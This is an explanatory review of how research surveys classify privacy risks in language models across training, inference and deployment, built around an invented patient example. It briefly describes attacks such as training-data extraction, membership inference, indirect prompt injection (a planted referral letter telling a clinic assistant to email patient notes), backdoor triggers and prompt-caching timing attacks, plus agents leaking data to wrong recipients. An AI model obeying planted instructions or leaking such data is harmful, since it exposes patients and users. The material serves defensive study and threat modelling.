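# How surveys classify the privacy risks of language models: training, inference and deployment

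## Language models, their stages and the basic privacy attacks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, much of it by or about real people. Users then enter more such text, including medical questions, contracts and whole inboxes. Since 2023 researchers have published many surveys (papers that review and organise other papers) on how these systems expose personal or confidential information. Every survey has a classification, the set of categories into which it sorts the risks. Most classifications are organised by stage (a period or part of the model's life), by type of attack, or by both.

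The vocabulary is easier to learn through an example. In this invented one, Ana writes "Ana Ruiz, 41, takes drug X" on a forum for patients with her illness.

### One sentence on its way through a system

A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, adds the forum page to a corpus, the collection of text on which developers will train a model. Even before a model exists, Ana's prescription is exposed to the staff who handle the corpus, and to anyone if its compilers put it online. Corpora also contain data that nobody meant to collect. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a finding that the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, held about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of them on more than one page.

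The developer then uses the corpus for pre-training, the first, large round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set for a particular use. Ana's sentence could also enter at this stage, if her clinic fine-tunes a model on its old patient letters. The model may write the sentence out when somebody's input leads up to it, even though nobody can read it directly from the parameters. The wrong reader is now anyone who can use the model, even someone who isn't looking for Ana. Mireshghallah and Li count innocent users and bystanders, as well as malicious users, among those who may see leaked training text.

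Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output. In the attack names "membership inference" and "attribute inference", the word has its ordinary meaning of drawing a conclusion. Deployment is putting the model into a service or product that people use. A researcher who tries out a model on a laptop does inference without deployment, though surveys differ on where deployment begins and what it includes.

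Now Ana's daughter types the sentence into a chatbot to ask about side effects. No model is being trained, but a hosted service receives the prompt word for word, as *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out. Encryption in transit and in storage does not stop the provider from knowing the contents, according to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) by Shanmugarasa, Ding and colleagues (2025). *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* by Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) uses the term "prompt privacy" for the protection of a user's query, including attached documents and images. The adversary may be in the communication channel or at the provider itself.

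The provider usually keeps the exchange in a chat log, which other people may read. Google tells users in the terms for its Gemini apps that human reviewers will read conversations. A court can order a provider to keep its logs, and a thief can copy them. Users of the chatbot Grok unintentionally made more than 370,000 conversations searchable on the web by pressing a "share" button. Mireshghallah and Li describe this and several similar cases. Leaks of this kind don't involve the model itself. The logged sentence can also be collected as training data. By September 2025, every major provider Mireshghallah and Li examined had adopted terms that allow it to collect consumers' data unless they opt out.

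The clinic, meanwhile, has put its letters about Ana into a document store for a staff assistant. The assistant works by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means looking up documents in a store and adding them to the model's input before it answers. A retriever compares the question with the stored documents and picks the closest matches, the system adds these to the prompt, and the model answers from the combined text. This lets the clinic update what the assistant draws on without retraining the model. It also means that a receptionist whose question about delivery dates happens to fetch Ana's letter may read about her treatment, even if the model has never seen a word about her in training. Where a system's builders meant it only to summarise a document, a user can sometimes get the document's text simply by asking for it, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial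 Machine Learning*, observe. (Theirs is the reference taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute.)

An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through tools, such as searching files or sending e-mail. Ana's daughter asks an agent to arrange a delivery, and it pastes the whole conversation, including the mention of the drug, into a message to the courier. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this failure "recipient misalignment", meaning that an agent sends someone content that is suitable only for a different recipient. In its other scenarios, agents pick up private items next to the right one on the screen, or answer a vague request by sending everything in view. In larger systems, a main agent splits a task and hands the pieces to other agents and outside applications. Shanmugarasa and colleagues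 warn that this makes it difficult to track where the data goes, and therefore to list everyone who might read Ana's sentence.

### What an attacker can do

Most of Ana's troubles so far needed no attacker, but surveys name many of their categories after attacks. What an attacker can do depends first on access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a hosted chatbot. With white-box access, they can inspect the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calling anything between that and black-box access "grey-box". Someone who downloads a model with public parameters but no public training data is therefore a white-box attacker under the looser definition and a grey-box attacker under theirs.

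*Memorisation* is a model's retention of particular training text in a form that it can reproduce, a property that attackers exploit. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, write that it grows with the size of the model, the length of training and the number of times a text recurs in the data. Those leaked passwords were therefore more likely to be memorised because they appeared on several pages.

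*Training data extraction* is the recovery of training text from a model. The attacker might type "Ana Ruiz, 41, takes" and see how the model continues, or generate a lot of text and pick out the passages that look most like training data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) recounts how researchers used the second method to get a person's full name, address and phone number out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A fluent continuation is weak evidence of extraction, since the model may have made up a plausible drug. When Makhlouf and colleagues test extraction, they therefore count both all the e-mail addresses and phone numbers that a model produces and those that they can also find in its training data.

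In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in a data set that a model was trained on or draws on. One widely used version relies on the model's loss L(x), which is high when the model predicts the record x badly. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever L(x) < t, where the threshold t is the average loss on training examples. For a RAG store, the attacker can instead send part of a document as a query and measure how closely the answer resembles the whole document. Confirming membership can itself do harm. For example, if a clinical model's training set holds only patients with one disease, knowing that a patient's record is in it reveals the diagnosis.

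Surveys of language models mostly use *attribute inference* to mean deducing a fact about a person, such as home town or age, from text that does not state it. For example, Ana never names her city, but she mentions a tram line and a local festival, and a model infers the city from these two clues. The model need not have memorised anything about Ana. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as inferring a sensitive attribute of a training record from partial knowledge of that record. In this case, the attacker knows Ana's name and age and wants to infer the drug listed in her record. Because the definitions differ, anyone merging lists of attacks from several sources should check which one each source uses.

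The term *model inversion* is used even more loosely. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines it as reconstructing training data, or representative features of it, from a model's outputs, gradients or embeddings (lists of numbers that encode the meaning of a text). Vassilev and colleagues describe the early attacks on classifiers, which recovered features typical of a class in the training data but could not directly recover a training record. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), "inverting" a language model means recovering the input from the output, which puts the daughter's prompt at risk rather than the training set. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) covers both kinds.

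*Gradient leakage* is the recovery of training text from gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters that are computed from each batch of text during training. It matters most in federated learning, where several parties train one model together by sending their updates to a server without sharing their data. If five hospitals train a model this way, Ana's letter stays at her hospital, but anyone who sees the updates may be able to reconstruct it. Ordinary chatbot users don't see the updates, so they can't carry out this attack.

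*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A user can inject instructions directly. In the indirect form, a third party hides them in content that the system will fetch. For example, a referral letter could include an instruction for the clinic's assistant to email out the latest patient notes. Injection can also make a system give wrong answers or stop working, so Vassilev and colleagues list it under several attacker goals, including breaching privacy.

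A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually through poisoned training data, and later sets off with a trigger such as an odd phrase. It threatens privacy when the trigger makes the model output records. The weakness enters the system at one stage and is exploited at another. Makhlouf and colleagues place the injection in training and the use at inference, and they assume white-box access to plant the backdoor and black-box access to trigger it.

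### Two senses of "privacy"

Many of these definitions treat privacy as keeping a record secret, and the usual safeguards fit that idea. Sanitisation removes names, numbers and other identifying strings from text. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone who sees the result of a computation can learn about any single record in the data. Brown and colleagues object that ordinary language does not come in records with clear borders. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave her secret in Bob's.

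The other sense comes from contextual integrity, the theory of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its setting. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, restate the five parameters that anyone describing a flow has to fill in:

- the sender
- the subject, whom the information is about
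- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information passes, such as "with consent" or "in confidence"

Ana (sender) tells her doctor (recipient) in confidence (transmission principle) which drug (information type) she (subject) takes, and this flow of information is appropriate. If the same sentence goes to her employer instead, the flow breaks a norm. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) builds test cases this way. In one, a coworker knows about Jordan's chronic illness and has permission to share it, and the person asking varies between a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger and a journalist.

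The two senses of privacy lead to different conclusions about Ana's forum post. If privacy is secrecy, she gave it up when she posted. According to Engelmann and Nissenbaum, calling data "publicly available" specifies only the type of information and none of the other parameters, so the label is not enough to decide whether a company may scrape it. The theory does not always give an answer either. Some flows are so new that no norm covers them, and a flow that breaks an old norm may still be legitimate if it serves the purposes of its setting.

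Researchers often cite contextual integrity but measure something else. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply it to language models and found only one that judged whether information flows were appropriate. The other eight instead looked at leaks of "sensitive" data, at whether as little as possible was shared, or at compliance with the law. A survey that names the theory may therefore still be measuring leaks of secrets. The term "privacy" is also sometimes applied to things other than people. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, count the theft of a model's parameters as a privacy compromise.

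### What a classification is for

A classification helps people find risks. Someone who checks the clinic's assistant against a list of attacks on training data will test whether the model reproduces old letters, but may never look at the chat log, which contains the daughter's question. A classification with a category for logs would remind them to check it.

Classifying risks by stage also helps to assign responsibility. Vassilev and colleagues note that with generative models, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. In Ana's case, one company scraped her post, another hosts the chatbot, and the clinic runs the document store. Her complaint about the receptionist should go to the clinic, and the company that pre-trained the model could not fix the problem.

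The choice of safeguard also depends on the stage. Differentially private training limits what a model retains about any one record, but it does not protect a prompt in a log. Access rules on the store would have stopped the receptionist, but they have no effect on text that the model has memorised. Some measures apply at several stages. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) recommends detecting and masking personal details in prompts, retrieved documents and training text. Ganesh and colleagues caution that, at any stage, attackers can often infer the masked details from the remaining words. A backdoor classified by its origin calls for checks on the training data, while one classified by its exploitation calls for monitoring the running model's output.

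## Choosing a survey by what it covers and how it sorts the risks

Many surveys offer a checklist for a system like the clinic's assistant, but no two of the lists match. Part of the difference comes from scope, since a survey of training-data leaks doesn't need to cover the chat log. Much of the rest comes from the sorting principle, which is the question the authors ask first about every threat. Authors who ask what an attacker can see will leave out the receptionist who comes across Ana's letter, because she attacked nobody, while authors who ask whose data reached whom will include her.

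### What each survey covers

Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, and Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, both described their work as the first survey of the field. Smith and colleagues covered only leaks of training data. Neel and Chang covered five research topics: memorisation, attacks, privacy-preserving training, copyright, and unlearning (removing the influence of a record from a trained model). Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy in Large Language Models*, collected attacks and defences, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, added the private information that users disclose themselves. These four surveys are now mainly of historical use. None has a category for agents in its list of threats, and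 Yan and colleagues complained that privacy research still focused on small, old models such as GPT-2.

The surveys of 2025 differ in how much they cover beyond the model itself. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) and *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stay close to the older list of attacks. Shanmugarasa and colleagues give most of their space to prompts, outputs and agents. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the products built around a model and the people who use models to spy on others. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) covers only agents, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers security as well as privacy.

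| Survey | Date | Privacy only, or security too | First sorting principle | Limits the authors set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 2023 | Privacy | Dimensions on which attacks differ | Leaks of training data only |
| Neel and Chang | 2023 | Privacy and copyright | Research topic | Legal and policy work only in brief |
| Li and colleagues | 2023, revised 2024 | Privacy, with many general security attacks | Stage of the attack, then the attacker's access | Attacks and defences, not the broad concept of privacy |
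| Yan and colleagues | 2024 | Privacy, including model theft | Passive leakage or active attack | Data privacy only |
| Miranda and colleagues | 2025 | Privacy, including model theft | Attacks or solutions | No copyright |
| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | Privacy, including model theft | Leakage or attack, then the target | Focus on privacy |
| Shanmugarasa and colleagues | 2025 | Privacy only | Training data, prompts, outputs or agents | No wider security; training data only in brief |
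| Du and colleagues | 2025 | Privacy, including fraud | Model data, systems or malicious use | For model data, only the two most prominent threats |
| Mireshghallah and Li | 2025 | Privacy | Kind of incident | A position paper, arguing a case |
| Lahjouji and Colaco | 2026 | Privacy | Data source that an agent touches | No memorisation in stand-alone models |
| *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* | 2026 | Both | Stage and layer of the application | None of the seven areas in its own comparison |

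The word "privacy" in the third column covers different risks in different surveys. Li and colleagues include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), many of which don't involve personal data. The surveys also differ on copyright. Neel and Chang give it a chapter. Miranda and colleagues exclude it, arguing that privacy protects personal information while copyright protects the makers of creative works. Du and colleagues include it indirectly, as one of the things at stake when someone extracts training text. The same extraction attack can recover Ana's forum post or a chapter of a novel, so anyone merging lists has to decide early whether recovering the novel counts as a privacy risk.

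### Sorting by how attacks differ

Smith and colleagues do without boxes. Their main table has one line per study and records several properties of each attack:

- the attacker's access, black-box or white-box
- the type of attack: membership inference, attribute inference or extraction
- the number of extra models that the attacker uses for comparison
- the data under attack, from pre-training, continued pre-training on a specialist field, fine-tuning, or examples placed in a prompt
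- the architecture of the model

The extraction of a person's contact details from GPT-2 therefore has four labels rather than a single category: black-box, extraction, pre-training data, and "decoder", the kind of architecture that generates text one piece at a time.

This layout makes studies easy to compare. It can show that two attacks with the same name need quite different access, and a nearly empty column shows where there has been little research. For example, only two of the listed studies involve white-box access, and three concern data in prompts. But the table lists a risk only if someone has studied an attack. Smith and colleagues mention stored chats in their introduction, but the table omits them because a chat log has no attacker whose access could be recorded.

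The approach is still in use. Makhlouf and colleagues treat four attacks (membership inference, extraction, attribute inference and backdoors) as combinations of a few dimensions, one of which is whether the risk comes from memorisation or from inference. This dimension separates a model that reproduces Ana's sentence from one that infers her city from a tram line, even if both answers appear on the same screen.

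### Sorting by what the attacker can reach

In their abstract, Li and colleagues promise to categorise attacks by the adversary's assumed capabilities. That is only half true of their summary table, which splits attacks by stage first (training, inference and "others") and lists what the attacker can reach second. The second level is the more useful one:

| What the attacker has | Attack |
|---|---|
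| The model alone | Training data extraction |
| The model's confidence in its outputs, plus a data set of the attacker's own | Membership inference |
| Embeddings, plus such a data set | Attribute inference, embedding inversion |
| Gradients, plus such a data set | Gradient leakage |
| The model and its training data | Backdoors |

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. Suppose a thief copies only the index of the clinic's document store, which holds the letters as lists of numbers. With an inversion model the thief may get Ana's letter back as prose. Li and colleagues consider this a worse threat than attribute inference, for two reasons. The attacker doesn't have to decide beforehand which sensitive facts to look for, and the result is the whole text. (They use "attribute inference" in yet another sense, for recovering facts from embeddings.)

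A provider can use this kind of classification to see what it gains by withholding something. For example, attacks that rely on confidence scores become harder if the interface doesn't return them. The classification works badly for people with ordinary access and no bad intentions. The receptionist has exactly the capabilities that the clinic gave her, and asking what an adversary could do with them distracts from the store's missing access rules.

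### Leakage, attacks and defences

Yan and colleagues divide threats by whether the attacker is passive or active. They list three kinds of passive leakage. First, users type in sensitive queries, as Samsung staff did when they gave ChatGPT confidential company data. Second, a series of harmless-looking questions can together reveal private information, such as a user's location from repeated questions about nearby landmarks. Third, a service learns its users' preferences. The active attacks are backdoors, membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference and model theft.

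Separating passive leakage from active attacks lets a survey cover harm that occurs without an attack, which a list of attacks tends to miss. Research had also neglected this harm. Of the 33 papers on threats that Yan and colleagues collected, five dealt with leakage. But the two categories overlap. Staab and colleagues showed that language models can guess personal attributes from people's Reddit posts, and Yan and colleagues cite that study both as passive "contextual leakage" and as an active attribute inference attack. Chen and colleagues, who use the same division, also cite it under both. The inference looks passive if a provider picks up facts about its own user, but active if a stranger runs a model on someone else's posts. A reader who counts entries in either survey will therefore count this threat twice.

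Chen and colleagues then split the attacks by target. Backdoors, model inversion and model theft are attacks on the model. Data stealing and training data extraction are attacks on data, and membership and attribute inference are attacks on users. This helps someone who wants to know what an attacker is after, but it separates similar attacks. Model inversion and training data extraction are in different groups, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both reconstruct training text. Their data-stealing attack also begins with a backdoor, so a reader who looks up backdoors will find only part of what the survey says about them.

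Both surveys also pair threats with defences. Yan and colleagues switch to sorting by stage when they cover defences, and include a diagram that links the defences back to the threats. Chen and colleagues use the same two groups for defences as for threats. They assign data cleaning, the detection of private information in outputs, and federated learning to leakage. They assign differential privacy, backdoor removal, cryptography and confidential computing, which protects data inside special hardware while a program processes it, to attacks. This arrangement makes defences easy to look up, but it is a bit too neat. Chen and colleagues count a user typing a diagnosis into a hosted chatbot as leakage, for example, but federated learning does not protect that user. One technique for keeping a model's decisions private also appears in both groups of defences.

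Miranda and colleagues follow the attack-and-defence pattern most plainly, describing attacks in one part, solutions in another and ready-made tools in a third. They sort the attacks into four groups: training data extraction, membership inference, model inversion and stealing, and threats at inference time. They sort the solutions by whether a developer applies them to the data or to the model. The data solutions are forms of anonymisation, with or without differential privacy. The model solutions are differentially private training, federated learning, unlearning and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

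The fourth group of attacks is named for a stage, while the others are named for techniques. Miranda and colleagues need it because the other attacks mostly target training data, and developers now put private material into prompts as well. In their example, a developer adapts a model to a task by showing it private examples in the prompt, and a malicious user of the finished service tries to extract them. This arrangement of attacks and solutions suits a developer who has a known threat and wants a remedy. It is less useful for risks that have no technical remedy, such as a court order to hand over logs, because the solutions half doesn't address them.

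### Sorting by where the information is

Shanmugarasa and colleagues sort the risks into four areas by which part of the system holds the information: training data, prompts, outputs and agents. Every output comes from something else on the list, so the separate area for outputs needs some defence, and they offer several reasons. People who put sensitive facts into a prompt don't expect to see them in the answer. A company that tailors a model with private data may expose a few people's information to a much larger public. Protecting the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the answer is safe. Even if a user keeps a passport number out of what the system retains, the model may still reveal their age or year of birth.

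Within training data, they distinguish memorisation (the cause) from the attack that exploits it (the mechanism) and the resulting leak of personal information (the consequence). Other surveys blur this distinction. Listing "memorisation", "membership inference" and "disclosure of personal data" as three separate risks counts one chain of events three times.

Anyone who has built such a product will recognize the four areas, and readers who have only thought about training will see that prompts and outputs matter too. The weakness of the areas is that they overlap, because information moves between them. Ana's daughter puts the name of the drug into a prompt, the agent passes it on, and it ends up in an output to the courier. That incident could fall under three of the four areas. Someone using this survey as a checklist should therefore write down the path the information takes instead of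 picking one area.

Du and colleagues sort privacy risks by where they originate. The first group covers risks to data that the model learned from or received as examples, which membership inference and extraction can expose. The second, "LLM-powered systems", covers leaks from the product around the model. One example is prompt caching, in which a provider saves computation by storing its processed version of the beginning of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins with the same words. Because reuse makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner, an attacker who sends guesses and times the answers can work out how another customer's prompt begins. This attack doesn't depend on the model memorising anything, so a survey confined to training data would miss it.

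The last group, malicious use, covers automated profiling and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). An attacker can use a model to collect a person's public posts, infer their job and habits, and draft a message that person is likely to believe. The victim may never have used a chatbot. Because nothing in the system has failed, classifications that start from a weakness in the model have no category for this risk.

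Du and colleagues put the theft of documents from a RAG store in the first group, because they treat retrieved documents as a kind of example in the prompt, but they put the theft of a chatbot's long-term memory in the second. Builders may well use both stores, and anyone who reads only the chapter on systems will miss the risk to documents. The heading "information exfiltration" is also very broad. It covers problems that different people have to fix, including an assistant that tells a manager about an employee's job search, a malicious web page that hijacks a browsing agent, and a "share" button whose links end up in search engines.

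### Sorting by incident: victim, viewer and role of the model

Mireshghallah and Li start with the kind of incident. For each kind, they name the data, the victim, who gets to see the data, and the model's role. A "bystander" is someone whose data is involved although they aren't using the system.

| Incident | Data | Victim | Who sees the data | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage through regurgitation | User interactions, public data | User, or bystander with public data | Innocent user, malicious user, innocent bystander | Data store |
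| Direct chat leakage through uninformed consent or a compromised provider | Full transcripts of user interactions | User | Innocent bystander, legal proceedings, malicious third party | Not directly involved |
| Indirect chat and context leakage through the flow of inputs and outputs | User interactions, retrieved documents, data from other services | User | Malicious third party | Autonomous agent |
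| Indirect attribute inference | Any available data from which a model can infer age, location and so on | Bystander | Malicious user | Inference engine |
| Direct attribute aggregation | Public data, searched for exact facts | Bystander with public data | Malicious user | Search engine |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In attribute inference, the model deduces a fact that doesn't appear in the text or picture. In April 2025, for instance, people on social media used OpenAI's models to identify where a photograph was taken, based on details such as a dim bar or a street corner. In aggregation, the model finds a fact that somebody has already published. Mireshghallah and Li give the example of a research agent that found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often use a pet's name as a security question, so knowing it can let someone into the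 person's account.

The column for the model's role is the best part of this classification because it shows that one of the five kinds of incident doesn't involve the model, so improving the model can't prevent it. For example, in January 2025 the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. The columns for victim and viewer are also useful because they show that in two rows the victim isn't a customer, and so has no settings to change or terms to refuse.

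The table still has gaps, and it doesn't fully cover the clinic example. When the receptionist's question retrieves Ana's letter, the use of a retrieved document suggests the third row. But that row lists a user as the victim and a malicious third party as the viewer, whereas Ana is a patient who never used the assistant and the receptionist meant no harm. Mireshghallah and Li mention innocent bystanders as viewers when they discuss that row, but they leave them out of the table. They also don't list an honest provider as a viewer, even though they devote pages to what providers do with conversations. Anyone who borrows the table should add a provider and an ordinary colleague to the fourth column.

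The purpose of a classification also matters. Mireshghallah and Li use theirs to argue that researchers concentrate on the first two rows and neglect the other three. To sort papers for this argument, they put membership inference and even model theft in the first row. But a membership test reproduces no text, so "regurgitation" describes it poorly, and the victim of model theft is usually a company. The five rows are more useful for asking questions about an incident than for classifying techniques.

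### Sorting by the data an agent touches

A conventional chatbot has one obvious place for a privacy check, just before the answer appears. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have no such place, because an agent reads several stores at once, passes information through intermediate steps, remembers things between sessions and often has wider permissions than its task needs. They therefore sort risks by data source, which they call a "surface", and for each surface they name the smallest unit whose disclosure would violate someone's privacy.

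| Data source | Sensitive unit | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and warehouses | Rows, columns, the database's structure, query results | Writes and runs queries, reads the rows that come back |
| Tables and files | Records, fields, contents of documents | Loads files and computes over them |
| RAG collections and their indexes | Passages, embeddings, retrieval scores | Searches for the closest passages |
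| Tools and outside services | What the agent sends, what it receives, side effects | Calls functions and passes data to them |
| Agent memory | Stored facts, past results, user history | Writes to memory and recalls it in later sessions |
| Communication between agents | Messages and shared context | Sends, receives and forwards results |

They define the categories by how access works, not by file format. A database table and a spreadsheet may hold the same patient records, but the database usually has rules about who may read which rows, while an agent that can open the spreadsheet can normally read all of it.

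Lahjouji and Colaco then separate two questions that the passive-or-active division runs together: what comes out, and what triggers it. They distinguish six outcomes:

- *Direct output leakage*: the agent puts sensitive data in its answer to the wrong person.
- *Intermediate-step leakage*: the data escapes earlier, for instance in a query that a logging system records.
- *Schema and metadata leakage*: the structure gives something away. A column headed "HIV status" tells an outsider what a clinic records, even with no rows in it.
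- *Inference and aggregation leakage*: an adversary deduces something that the agent never stated.
- *Compositional leakage*: two or more harmless releases disclose something together. One agent gives the time of Ana's appointment, and another says which department was open then.
- *Policy and consent violations*: accurate data reaches the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose.

The triggers are prompt injection, poisoned memory, excessive permissions and the compromise of another agent. A trigger can lead to several outcomes, which further tables list. Schema leakage comes mainly from the agent's own queries and error messages rather than from any of these triggers, so a classification by attack would probably have left it out.

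Lahjouji and Colaco's map lets a builder look up the typical leaks from each store and the measures against each leak. They firmly recommend information-flow control for a team that can adopt only one advanced measure, because it is the only one in their map that covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session. It labels each piece of data and stops labelled data from going where a policy forbids. The research behind this recommendation is still new, and they treat results from preprints as provisional.

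The drawback is that the tables cover everything else narrowly. They leave out what a stand-alone model has memorised, unless it bears on an agent's data. They show which data store leaks, but not whether the person harmed is a customer, a patient or a passer-by. All the concerns of contextual integrity have to fit into the last of the six outcomes.

### Which survey for which reader

Mireshghallah and Li's survey is the best choice for a regulator. Duties and rights attach to people and organisations, and this is the survey that identifies who is harmed and who sees the information in each case. It also separates customers, who had terms to read, from bystanders who never agreed to anything. Du and colleagues' malicious-use group is a useful supplement, because rules about how a provider handles its customers' data won't help someone whom a stranger profiles from public posts.

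An auditor can use the access column in Li and colleagues' survey to choose tests that fit the access they have. With only an interface to the model, for example, they can test for extraction but not for gradient leakage. The examples of particular attacks are old and need replacing, but sorting attacks by the access they require is still useful. An auditor whose brief includes the provider's conduct needs other sources for consent, retention and staff access, since no test of the model will reveal them.

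The dimensions of Smith and colleagues suit a literature review better than any set of categories. Each study gets one row with as many properties as it needs, so none has to be entered twice, as the Reddit study was. When agents arrived, a reviewer could have added a column without redoing the rest. If the review must also cover security, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* offers five properties to start with: stage, layer of the application, security objective, the attacker's abilities and the layer at which a defence works.

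According to *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), most of the earlier systematizations it examines don't look at the whole system, which makes them hard for engineers to apply to a real product. The paper makes an exception for Shanmugarasa and colleagues, whose four areas suit a simple chatbot well. Lahjouji and Colaco's six sources more closely match the design of an agent with a database behind it.

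The framework's own answer is to map the threats from generative AI onto LINDDUN, a scheme from privacy engineering that sorts by neither stage nor attack. Its name comes from the initials of seven categories, which *PriMod4AI* (2026) lists. In everyday terms they are:

- *linkability*: someone can connect two pieces of data about the same person
- *identifiability*: someone can tell who that person is
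- *non-repudiation*: the person can't deny having said or done something
- *detectability*: someone can tell that a record about the person exists
- *disclosure of information*: someone sees the contents
- *unawareness*: the person doesn't know what happens to their data
- *non-compliance*: the handling breaks a law or policy

The engineer draws the system as a set of data flows and checks each flow against the seven categories. For the flow from the daughter's chatbot to the provider's log, the engineer asks who can read the log (disclosure) and whether she knows that people may review it (unawareness). An attack list would not have prompted either question. Membership inference, which is common on attack lists, fits under detectability, but an engineer who had never heard of it might not think of it there. *PriMod4AI* tries to close that gap by having a language model apply the seven categories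 to each flow together with a separate collection of AI-specific threats. The model must name the source and the stage of every threat it reports, so even a method that starts from data flows needs a definition of stages.

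## Deciding where training, inference and deployment begin and end

Surveys that sort risks by stage nearly all use the words "training", "inference" and "deployment", but they divide the stages differently, so their lists are harder to combine than the shared terms suggest. For example, when a user asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects, one survey counts the exchange as inference and another as deployment.

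### Four schemes side by side

De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sort 17 vulnerabilities into training, inference and deployment stages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, wanted a finer division than training and inference, and described five "scenarios": pre-training, fine-tuning, RAG systems, deployment and agents. The published version, *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2026), has only four. The longest scheme, in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, has eight stages.

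| What happens | De Maio and colleagues: three stages | Wang and colleagues, 2024: five | Wang and colleagues, 2026: four | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang: eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone collects text for the corpus | Training | Pre-training | Pre-training | Data collection and curation |
| A developer pre-trains the model | Training | Pre-training | Pre-training | Pre-training |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | Training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Post-training alignment |
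| The developer publishes the model's files | No stage of its own | Pre-training | Pre-training | Packaging and supply chain |
| The system looks up documents | No stage of its own | RAG systems | Deployment | Retrieval and memory |
| The model answers a prompt | Inference | Deployment | Deployment | Prompting and inference |
| The model uses a tool | Deployment (as a plug-in) | Agents | Agents | Tool and agent execution |
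| Staff keep logs and install updates | No stage of its own | No stage of its own | No stage of its own | Deployment and maintenance |

Anyone who cites Wang and colleagues should say which version they mean, because the main titles differ by a single letter. The version posted in June 2024 has five scenarios. The current version is a revision with four scenarios, posted in September 2025 and published in the March 2026 issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*.

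In 2024 Wang and colleagues treated RAG separately because it involves no retraining and is independent of both pre-training and fine-tuning. They described two attackers: a contributor who plants text in the document store, and a user who writes prompts to steal its contents. In the published version they moved RAG into deployment, calling it a "deployment framework" alongside the practice of putting examples or rules into a prompt. They discuss the theft of retrieved documents under "prompt stealing" because a retrieved document becomes part of the prompt.

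That is technically sound, but it has a drawback for someone using the survey as a checklist. The only attacker in the new deployment scenario is a malicious user who can do nothing but write prompts. An outsider who plants a false referral letter in the clinic's store doesn't fit that description. The survey puts an agent's memory under agents instead, though it is also a store that the system reads from.

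The current version also omits federated learning from its list of additional topics, which was "federated learning, unlearning and watermarking" in 2024. A reader interested in training shared between hospitals may therefore still want the older version.

### What "deployment" means

De Maio and colleagues define deployment as the integration of a model into an application, with its programming interfaces, plug-ins and screens. The daughter's question and the model's answer are therefore part of inference, while a badly protected interface that carries the question falls under deployment.

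Wang and colleagues include answering prompts in their deployment scenario, which starts when a model's owner opens it to users. They have no stage called inference. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate inference from deployment, but they divide them differently from De Maio and colleagues. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's last stage, "deployment and maintenance", covers running the service: monitoring it, keeping logs, installing updates, restoring earlier versions and responding to incidents. They put plug-ins in their stage for tools and agents, while De Maio and colleagues put them under deployment.

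Other authors don't separate deployment from inference. An overview of backdoors by Liu and colleagues, which De Maio and colleagues cite, has only "training-time" and "inference-time" threats. De Maio and colleagues also describe a classification of poisoning attacks in which "deployment" is one of the four parts of an attack's specification and has nothing to do with products. It covers matters such as whether the attacker targets the model or the data.

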